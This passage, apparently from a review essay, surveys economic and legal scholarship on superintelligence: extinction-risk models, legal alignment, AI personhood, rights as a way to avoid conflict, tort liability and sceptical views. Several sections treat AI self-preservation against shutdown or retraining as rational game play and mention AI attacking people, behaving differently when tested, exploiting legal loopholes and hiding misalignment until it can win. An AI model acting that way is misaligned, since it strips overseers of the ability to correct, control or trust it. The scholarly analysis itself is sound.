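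One objection is that the paperclip maker could program its specialist to hand over any power it gathered. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it would keep gathering power. Bostrom's agent keeps counting its 32 paperclips for the same reason. But this reply depends on a superintelligence being no better than people at giving another system the right goals. If it were better, it could create the specialist safely.

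Gans accepts that the result also fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. He leaves this question to AI researchers and says his paper is not really a call for complacency.

Current technology gives some reason to doubt his assumption that self-improvement needs separate agents with separate goals. Developers improve a model by training it further, and they can run thousands of copies of it. Copies that shared a goal would not have the conflict of interest the argument depends on. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that agents can work together on a large scale, though it does not show that they shared a lasting goal. Thompson's model also assumes a superintelligence strong enough to control any agents it creates.

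The argument also does not apply to AI that people themselves design to gain power, such as a military system. A government that built one would be making the mistake that Gans's machine avoids.

### Keeping restraint worthwhile

If incentives can restrain a superintelligence, the law should ensure that it does not benefit from harming people. The sanctions case is the most useful guide. Regulators could require hospitals and power companies to keep backups for any AI they rely on, so that officials could disconnect a dangerous system without intolerable losses. Competition law could help preserve several independent systems, but this would conflict with proposals to confine advanced AI to a few guarded sites.

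Thompson also warns against designing AI that cares only about the near future. Some safety researchers favour such designs because a short-sighted system has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson is right that a short-sighted system would be worse if nobody could stop it, since it would take everything at once. But short-sightedness probably makes a system safer while people can still switch it off, which is when regulation can have the most effect.

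Gans thinks controlling access to resources is the key to limiting harm. He mentions proposals to stop AI systems from owning property and suggests that such rules might enforce themselves, because a weak AI could gain more from the protection of property rights than from violating them. This argument again holds only if the AI remains weak.

Even the optimistic economic argument favours regulation before a superintelligence exists, because nobody can know in advance whether such a system would find people useful, and a regulator could do nothing if it did not.

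### How much risk growth could justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks when people should accept a chance of extinction for the sake of growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, supposes that AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year that people use it. The question is how long they should go on. The answer depends on how much they value extra consumption, which Jones describes with a standard utility function:

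u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. The parameter γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling people's consumption halves the value of a further dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

Jones sets the parameter ū to match the value Americans place on their lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. In the model, another year of AI brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. That ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten.

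| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the chance of extinction is 2% a year instead of 1%, the limit falls from ten to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never start, for any of these values of γ.

Risk aversion matters so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is greater than 1. When γ is 2, utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. In a second version of the model, people take a single gamble on AI, which either makes consumption infinite at once or causes extinction. They should accept at most a 7% chance of extinction when γ is 2, and 2.6% when it is 3. When γ is 1 or less, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds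 that result unappealing and notes that most economists use higher values of γ.

A ceiling on utility also helps with Pascal's mugging, an objection that Naudé raises. Someone who simply multiplies rewards by probabilities will accept a terrible deal if a swindler promises a large enough reward. With a ceiling, no promise of wealth alone can justify a large risk.

### Longer lives and other assumptions

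Jones's results become much less cautious if AI also helps people live longer. If it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the acceptable chance of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

Jones discounts the future by 1% a year plus the death rate, for a total of 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. A benefit worth 1 a year then has a present value of 1/0.02, or 50, without AI and 1/0.015, or about 67, with it. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, people would accept a 25% chance of losing everything in exchange for longer lives, even if they became no richer.

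This makes some sense for one person deciding about their own life, but it is less convincing for humanity as a whole. Jones acknowledges that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, whereas many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI does not lengthen lives. If it does, the acceptable risk exceeds 90% in one of Jones's calculations, partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. Few legislators would accept a 90% chance of extinction on those grounds, and the result is better read as a warning about the method.

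The model also leaves out the option of waiting. It compares using AI now with not using it, but a delay might be better than either if research could make AI safer in the meantime.

People with different incomes would also choose differently. When γ is 2, an average American should refuse AI that brings 10% growth if the yearly chance of extinction is above about 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes half as much and about 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much. Extinction would kill the citizens of rich and poor countries alike, but their governments could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to continue.

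For regulators, Jones's model implies a limit on acceptable risk, but that limit depends heavily on non-technical judgements, which the Frontier Act's cost-benefit test would leave to assessors. Suppose two assessors both expect 10% growth and set γ at 2. One who also expects AI to halve the death rate, as someone who shared Amodei's hopes for medicine might, could accept a 29% chance of extinction, while the other would accept at most 4.9%. Even without fixing a maximum risk, Congress could narrow such differences by stating which benefits count and what evidence a developer needs for them.

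### What prevention is worth

A later paper by Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will continue and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Unlike Posner, Jones does not use a lower value of life for unlikely catastrophes, and his main calculation counts only people alive today. His case for spending therefore does not depend on disaster being nearly certain or on concern for people not yet born.

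Jones compares the risk from advanced AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP responding to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He admits that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount, but the comparison suggests that people will give up a great deal to avoid a small risk of death.

Jones's main example starts with a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. He then runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations, and is at least 1% in about 65% of them. It is zero in a third of them, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce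 it. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones saying that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. At $10 million a life, reducing the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 a person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, roughly four times as much. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to count the decade of spending as one year. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably much too high as well.

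A simpler calculation shows what it would take to justify spending 1% of GDP for ten years:

$85,000 × 1% × 10 = $8,500 a person

If a life is valued at $10 million, this spending is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Under Jones's main assumptions, it would achieve less than half that reduction. It would be worthwhile if the initial risk were above about 2.5%, or if the first few hundred billion dollars reduced the risk more than he assumes, and both are plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the spending would be worth about twice its cost.

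The case for spending therefore depends mainly on how large the risk is and how much spending would reduce it, and nobody has measured the effect of spending. That uncertainty favours increasing the budget in stages and checking the results, as McGinnis proposed in 2010, over an immediate jump to $310 billion a year.

Governments have a good economic reason to get involved. An AI company that caused a catastrophe would bear only a tiny part of the harm, so it has too little reason to pay for prevention. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and spending the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would also make large training runs more expensive, which might slow development a little.

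His comparison with Covid-19 also applies to regulation. Most of what the country "spent" on the pandemic was lost output, not money from a budget. Growth lost to mandatory safety tests or a pause in development is the same kind of cost. If a pause reduced the risk of extinction as much as a research programme did and cost the economy no more, it would be just as good an investment.

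## How lawyers treat it: AI agents inside the legal order

Thompson's superintelligence buys zinc, posts a bond and pays for goods in advance. Under present law no AI system could do any of this in its own name, because none can own property, make a contract or go to court. Lawyers who write about superintelligence disagree about whether legislators should change that. Some would train AI agents to obey the law as it stands, some would give agents rights, and others would leave their status alone and put duties on the companies that build them.

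### A start-up staffed by agents

Kolt begins with what agents do, whatever their legal status. In his example, a founder sends agents to research a market, build a prototype and forecast revenue. Each agent either complies with the law or breaks it, even if no court could hold it liable, so Kolt calls them de facto subjects of law. In their statutes on frontier models, legislators in California and New York have worked around agents' lack of legal status by referring to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

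The start-up's agents soon need the law as well, which makes them what Kolt calls consumers of law. The research agent may have to buy non-public data. The prototype agent may need a patent licence and a non-disclosure agreement, and the agent that pitches to investors needs a contract to close the deal. If the data never arrives, the research agent cannot sue for a refund because it lacks standing, the right to bring a case, so a person would have to sue instead. Kolt notes that several websites already let AI agents hire people to act for them.

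Kolt also discusses agents as producers and enforcers of law. The start-up example can be extended to these roles, though Kolt does not do so himself. The model that drafts the start-up's licence could also help a ministry write the rules on copying data and help a judge research the dispute that follows. A Brazilian city used AI to draft a law on water meters in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to draft national laws, and some American federal judges use AI when they write opinions. Kolt expects agents eventually to decide which laws to enforce, and against whom.

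AI agents become subjects and consumers of law almost automatically once companies sell software that acts on its own, but they become lawmakers only if governments choose to hand decisions over to them.

### Theory, doctrine and institutions

Kolt contrasts two theories of why people obey the law. The first is that they fear punishment. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined laws as commands backed by punishment, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised readers to look at law as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences. A state that took this approach to AI agents could disable them, confiscate their assets or rewrite them. Kolt doubts this would work. Developers will not want to build in penalties that cost them business, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether threats would deter a system whose motives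 differ from a person's.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a well-functioning legal system use its rules as standards for judging their own conduct. An agent built to do this would obey even when nobody was watching, and would respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt shows why this matters with an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier. An AI system that has all the world's laws and financial data, and the goal of making as much profit as it legally can, will find loopholes nobody has thought of, including some that people could not understand. Punishment cannot prevent this, because the system has done nothing illegal.

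Legal doctrine would suffer because there are so few leading models. An agent that drafts a statute and another that decides cases under it may both run on the same model, so the second is unlikely to notice the first one's mistakes. Kolt also worries that agents could shape the rules that apply to them, for example by drafting lenient cryptocurrency rules that make it easier for agents to trade. He points out that Anthropic lists several of its Claude models as co-authors of Claude's "constitution", the document that guides their behaviour. The company invited the models to take this role, and they did not scheme to get it. The constitution is also a company document rather than law, and Anthropic's staff could presumably reject anything a model wrote.

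Kolt's concern about institutions is more serious. The rule of law requires that people can find out what the rules are, understand them and comply with them. Agents could change rules faster than anyone could learn them, give reasons no person could follow, or demand precautions no person could take. They could also detect and punish every minor offence. Kolt thinks this would make civil disobedience impossible and obstruct reform, because people who challenge a bad law often have to break it first. Such enforcement would also strengthen whoever controlled the agents, making rule by a small group easier.

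### Training AI to follow the law

Kolt's preferred response is "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Programmers would not have to invent their own rules of behavior, because legislatures and courts have already written many detailed ones. Researchers have begun to test whether agents commit insider trading, produce deceptive advertising or infringe copyright. Simply telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes improves the results.

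These tests will become less informative as agents become more capable. A superintelligence could avoid obvious violations and commit ones that people cannot detect. Current agents can often tell when they are being tested, and they behave differently when they notice. Kolt suggests using advanced AI systems to check other AI systems, though he admits this has risks too. It works only if the checking system is trustworthy.

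Perfect obedience might not be enough either, because the law was written for people. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Lawyers could define equivalents for machines, or developers could train agents to avoid anything that would be unlawful if a person did it. But billions of agents making quick decisions could do great damage together, even if each decision is lawful and harmless on its own. Kolt concedes that companies and governments already pose a similar problem, and that the law's record in handling them is mixed.

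The most awkward difficulty is circularity. If AI agents help write the law, training them to follow it no longer holds them to a standard people set.

Claude's constitution does not include obeying the law among its "hard constraints", but a legislature could now require AI models' constitutions to put law first. Amodei has said that, in principle, every model could be required to have a constitution that opens with a common section taking precedence over the rest, and Kolt suggests that this section could be about law. The requirement would be a small burden on developers, but it would change only the instructions a company gives its model, so it would do little about failures of inner alignment.

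### Whether AI should have legal personality

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, as people and companies do. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, divides the arguments for giving it to AI into instrumental ones (it would be useful) and inherent ones (AI deserves it). He concludes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality today, but that none is required to and none should.

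The instrumental argument for giving AI agents legal personality relies on the example of companies. A company can own property and owe money because this makes business simpler, not because anyone thinks it has feelings. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that a self-driving car with legal personality would own nothing, so its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which could not pay. Trade does not require the change either, because laws such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already recognise contracts that software makes on a user's behalf, and these contracts bind the user.

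A legislature could address the problem of the penniless car by requiring every electronic person to hold capital or insurance. That would protect victims up to the amount of the cover, but a manufacturer could still use the car's separate legal status to avoid paying the rest. Chesterman prefers to require financial security while keeping humans and companies responsible.

The inherent argument appeals to history. Legal systems once treated slaves as property and wives as part of their husbands, and later recognised both as full persons. They have been much slower to include animals. In 2014 a New York court refused to free a chimpanzee named Tommy, reasoning that rights presuppose duties, although critics replied that babies have rights and no duties. Chesterman thinks the case for AI is weaker still, because people readily see emotions in any machine with eyes, a voice or a name. That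 warning is sensible, but he also says flatly that machines do not suffer, while accepting that nobody understands consciousness even in people. Given that uncertainty, he can claim only that nobody has shown that a machine suffers.

Both grounds for legal personality could fail for a superintelligence. Instrumental personality is a tool of government that works because the state can fine or dissolve a company. A superintelligence might foresee and defeat any attempt to do the same to it, and calling it a legal person would not make it pay a fine. The inherent ground assumes that people decide who deserves recognition, but they might be unable to judge a mind very different from their own, and such a mind could act without waiting for their decision. Chesterman suggests the question may eventually be whether AI will recognise people.

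He sets out several options for governments:

- reserve legal personality for people and their institutions;
- make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines;
- let AI act on people's behalf in fields such as trading and logistics, with people remaining liable;
- agree on an international charter so that no country changes the status of AI alone.

Chesterman expects that if one state recognised AI systems as legal persons, others would probably accept that status. Developers could then register their systems in the most permissive country, as shipowners do, which would weaken other countries' laws.

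### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems legal rights in order to protect people, a reason that doesn't depend on what the machines deserve. Their article is about AGI that has different goals from people, can anticipate what others will do, and is powerful enough to make a fight dangerous for both sides.

In this model, people and AI are two players in a game, and each can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. In the payoff table, each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

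| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

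Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes both sides towards this outcome. An AI system is its developer's property, and a developer whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. If the system resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the developer, so the system would have reason to treat all of them as opponents.

The model depends on the assumption that whoever strikes gains a large advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, including some where each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other side to be peaceful too. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

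Salib and Goldstein argue that the usual legal response to violence, forbidding it and punishing offenders, would not deter an AI that already expects people to switch it off or erase its goals. The law would have nothing left to threaten it with, just as it gives a murderer who already faces execution no reason to spare the witnesses.

A bare right not to be switched off looks more promising, since it gives the AI something to lose. Under their version of this right, people can still make the AI work for them all the time, but they face a penalty for deleting it or changing its goals. The payoffs become:

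| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500; 3,500 | 3,000; 3,000 |

An exploited AI now does better by obeying, which yields 1,500 rather than 1,000. People do better by exploiting an obedient AI than by ignoring it, since they get 3,500 rather than 3,000. The result is stable, but oddly, if people become kinder and leave the AI alone, it does best by attacking them.

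The arrangement is also fragile. It divides a total of 5,000, and the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey while people need more than 3,000 to honor it. If war is slightly more destructive and the total is only 3,999, no division satisfies both. The AI would also doubt that the right would last. Its gains come entirely at people's expense, so people will always be tempted to repeal the right, and the temptation grows if they expect the AI to become more powerful later.

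Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies have to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. Contracts let a buyer and a seller deal without trusting each other, because a court can make whoever defaults pay. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce millions of ordinary bargains, such as an AI supplying a cancer drug in return for computing power. An attack would end this trade and the benefits it brings to both sides.

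A small calculation shows how this could change the game. Suppose that peace is worth 3,000 to each side now, as before, and that trade adds 500 a year from next year. An AI that attacked people who trusted it would get 5,000 once. With *d* as the discount factor from Thompson's model, peace is worth more if:

3,000 + 500*d*/(1 − *d*) > 5,000, so *d* > 0.8

People face the same calculation. But if either side expects an attack, it still does better to attack than to be caught unprepared. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side must believe that the other also wants peace to continue. Salib and Goldstein think law can help with this too, because settled legal rules give everyone the same expectations.

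The proposal would also make punishment useful again, because an AI with savings and customers has something to lose and a court could deter it with a fine. This is an advantage over Kolt's disabled or rewritten agents, which may have little reason to care about a lesser penalty.

The proposal would face more political opposition than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They criticise rights based on AI welfare as an expensive gift that voters are unlikely to make, and cite factory farming as evidence of how little people will pay to prevent suffering. But developers invest in models because they own everything the models produce. An AI that could keep its earnings and choose its customers would be worth far less to its developer, which would lobby hard against the change. Kolt worries that AI systems with broad rights might use their wealth to shape the law in their own favour, as some companies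 have. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading would outweigh this danger.

### When one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AI of "moderate" power. If people are much stronger than the AI, as they were when they could switch off GPT-4 at will, it cannot attack successfully and people do not need to offer it anything in exchange for cooperation. Giving it rights might still be fair, but would not make people safer.

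If the AI is much stronger, it can win even if people fight back, and their resistance no longer reduces its payoff from attacking. It can also use their land and energy afterwards. If these resources would bring it 300 a year and trade would bring it 500, it now prefers peace only if *d* is above about 0.91. If the resources would bring it as much as trade does, it never prefers peace. Salib and Goldstein answer that comparative advantage may keep human labour valuable to AI for longer than many people expect, but comparative advantage does not guarantee people a living, either here or in Thompson's model.

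Enforcement also fails. A contract changes the parties' incentives only if the court is stronger than both of them. Once an AI can ignore a judgment, its contracts only state what it currently intends, and human property rights depend on its goodwill.

The prospect of a day when the AI no longer needs people could also undermine cooperation long before it arrives. If both sides can foresee that day, people have reason to attack before it comes, and the AI has reason to attack before they do. Salib and Goldstein use similar reasoning against the right not to be switched off. They argue that a peace with a known end tends to collapse early, because each side has reason to break it before the other does. They think trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it, but that holds only while both expect the gains to continue.

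Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore most convincing if people and AI remain roughly equal for a long period. They expect such a period, and they define moderate power broadly enough to include some systems that most people would call superhuman. An intelligence explosion could make the period very short. They say it might be wise to forbid dangerous AI until researchers can make it safe, if governments could manage that, and they propose AI rights in case governments cannot.

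### Putting the duties on developers

Other lawyers want to act earlier, while humans still make the decisions. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue that governments should regulate AI technology itself, not only its uses. Rules on medical or hiring software would miss a general-purpose model that became dangerous before anyone had chosen a use for it. The bills that would license or audit frontier developers follow this approach. Its drawback, which McGinnis identified in 2010, is that a regulator has to know what to require.

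Liability avoids this difficulty by making developers pay for the harm they cause and leaving them to work out how to prevent it. This liability comes from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, defends the approach against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper rules. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, Weil says that American tort law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and restricts punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

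Negligence is hard to prove when nobody knows how to align an advanced system, since a developer can say it took every precaution known at the time. Weil would apply strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. Courts already apply strict liability to both. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

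None of this solves the largest problem, that no defendant can pay for a catastrophe. If a life is valued at $10 million, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for 5% of it before going bankrupt, so the other 95% would not affect its decisions. After an extinction, there would be no court to award damages. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters like these. He proposes charging developers for them in advance. When a smaller accident happens, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

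Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the developer bear all of it, the court would have to charge ten times as much when the smaller accident occurs:

$10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million

A large developer could pay that. But the same formula gives $800 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and $8 quadrillion for the 1% chance in Jones's main example. No insurer would cover such sums, so requiring that coverage would amount to a moratorium on any model with an appreciable risk of extinction. Requiring only as much insurance as companies could buy would again leave most of the risk with everyone else.

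The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ so much that the choice of witness could change the damages a thousandfold. Legislators could set the figures by statute, but they would then be doing the regulator's job.

A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little to prevent the catastrophe. Weil recognises this danger in a comment on his summary. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. They might apply if an agent deceived its user to finish a task, because the remedy is better alignment, but probably not if a self-driving car misread a road sign.

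This restriction makes sense, but it cannot help if no smaller accidents come first. A misaligned superintelligence of the kind MIRI expects would behave well until it could win, so its developer would never face a lawsuit. Liability is much better suited to careless developers and to systems that fail often in minor ways. Only a regulator with the power to stop the developer beforehand could prevent a disaster that comes without warning.

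Giving AI systems legal personality could weaken developers' liability, even where legal personality works well. If an AI system could own property and answer for its own actions, its developer might argue that victims should sue the system instead. A legislature that adopted Salib and Goldstein's proposal would therefore need to keep the developer liable as well as the system, at least for harm that better training could have prevented.

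## The case that superintelligence is the wrong subject for law

Salib and Goldstein would rewrite property law for powerful AI, and Sanders and Casar would create a federal department to stop anyone building superintelligence. Many scholars of technology policy think such proposals address the wrong problem. Some consider the concept of superintelligence confused. Others expect AI to change society slowly enough for ordinary law to keep up. Still others believe that talk of superintelligence harmfully distracts people from the injuries AI causes now. Someone could accept any one of these claims without the others, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

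### Objections to the concept

In the subtitle of his *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls even the less ambitious idea of AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) treats AGI as a thought exercise, too poorly defined to guide research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

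Sceptics reject the usual picture of intelligence as a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people higher up, and machines able to pass them. They argue that intelligence is a collection of skills that do not rise together, and that what people can do depends only partly on their brains. In a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on*, Narayanan gave the example of a visitor from the ancient past. The visitor would think people today superintelligent because they have had more teaching and better tools, although their brains are no better than his. AI is another tool, so a better model also makes its users more capable. Narayanan thinks people who work with AI can stay ahead of AI that works alone.

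He adds that some limits in the world would hold for any machine, however intelligent. Chaos in the atmosphere makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. A new medical treatment often needs trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. Narayanan claims that in a surprising number of tasks, as in weather forecasting, people already perform close to the limit of what is possible, but he does not show how many.

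He also separates four milestones that people often conflate: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Reaching one does not guarantee any of the others. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the system had only tried thousands of small changes and kept those that worked. Replacing the judgement of every AI researcher would be a far greater achievement, yet people use the same phrase for both.

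These points refute some careless claims, including any suggestion that a clever enough machine could do anything. They weaken the risk argument less, because it requires only that a system could beat people in a conflict. If nobody can forecast next year's weather, that limit gives people no advantage over the system. Drug trials are slow because doctors must avoid hurting patients, and a system that wanted to hurt people would not need to run one. People with tools also do not always beat the tools alone. A chess grandmaster who overruled a modern program would usually make its play worse. Nobody knows how far war, politics and research resemble chess in this respect, and calling the concept of superintelligence incoherent does not answer that question.

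Another conceptual objection is that language models do not really think. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) responds to a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI had already arrived. He traces that claim to functionalism, the theory that anything that behaves or functions in the right way has a mind. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence requires sentience, which language models lack. Both objections matter to the debate about whether AI deserves rights, but they matter much less to a regulator worried about safety, since a program can break into a hospital's computers without understanding or feeling anything.

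### Why AI may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be as important as electricity but its effects to take decades, because a better method changes little until firms turn it into products and people reorganise their work around those products. This is their main argument, and it does not depend on the concept of superintelligence.

Electricity is their model for this. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from it, because owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The gains came when they rebuilt factories around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

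AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool that the software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why buyers are cautious. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had found without it.

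Ordinary office work changes faster, though less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In an interview for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan cited Altman's figures showing that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of paying users had been using the more advanced "reasoning" models on a given day.

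His 2026 keynote updates the argument for much better models. He and his colleagues measured leading models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose two agents each score 70% on a standard test. One always succeeds at the same seven tasks in ten and always fails at the other three, so a firm can safely assign it those seven. The other fails unpredictably three times in ten on every task, so somebody has to check all its work.

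Software engineering, where agents have spread fastest, shows another limit. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the job, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If agents do that third ten times faster, 100 hours of work shrink to about 70, so the engineer produces roughly 40% more, not ten times as much.

Sceptics can also point to failed predictions on the other side. Geoffrey Hinton forecast about a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. But Narayanan's evidence on jobs is not entirely consistent. In 2025 he and Kapoor named translators among the few occupations that had lost many jobs to AI, but he said in his keynote that translators' employment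 has stayed more or less stable.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disputes almost all of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits. A deeper problem is that the slow-diffusion argument concerns customers, while an intelligence explosion would begin inside an AI company, which has every reason to adopt its own tools quickly and does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less. The attack on Hugging Face fits that answer poorly, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, when no customer had deployed them.

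### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They do not oppose regulation. A review in Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan himself says policy should prevent AI from owning companies and hiring and firing people, though Salib and Goldstein's proposal would permit something close to that. He says such AI would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if it were aligned.

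The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs but not their view of danger. He thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against criminals, since an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. That leaves the question of whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

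Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years. Defenders used them too, with better access to the systems they were protecting, and software became safer. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the early years of the internet were painful, with teenagers able to take down major websites. To reduce similar harm from AI, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

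Critics of regulating superintelligence doubt that governments could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. This is a strong objection to controls meant to keep existing capabilities away from criminals, but a weaker one to a limit on training more powerful systems, since followers would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. Training a new frontier model also requires far more chips and data-centre capacity than running an old one, so far fewer groups can do it.

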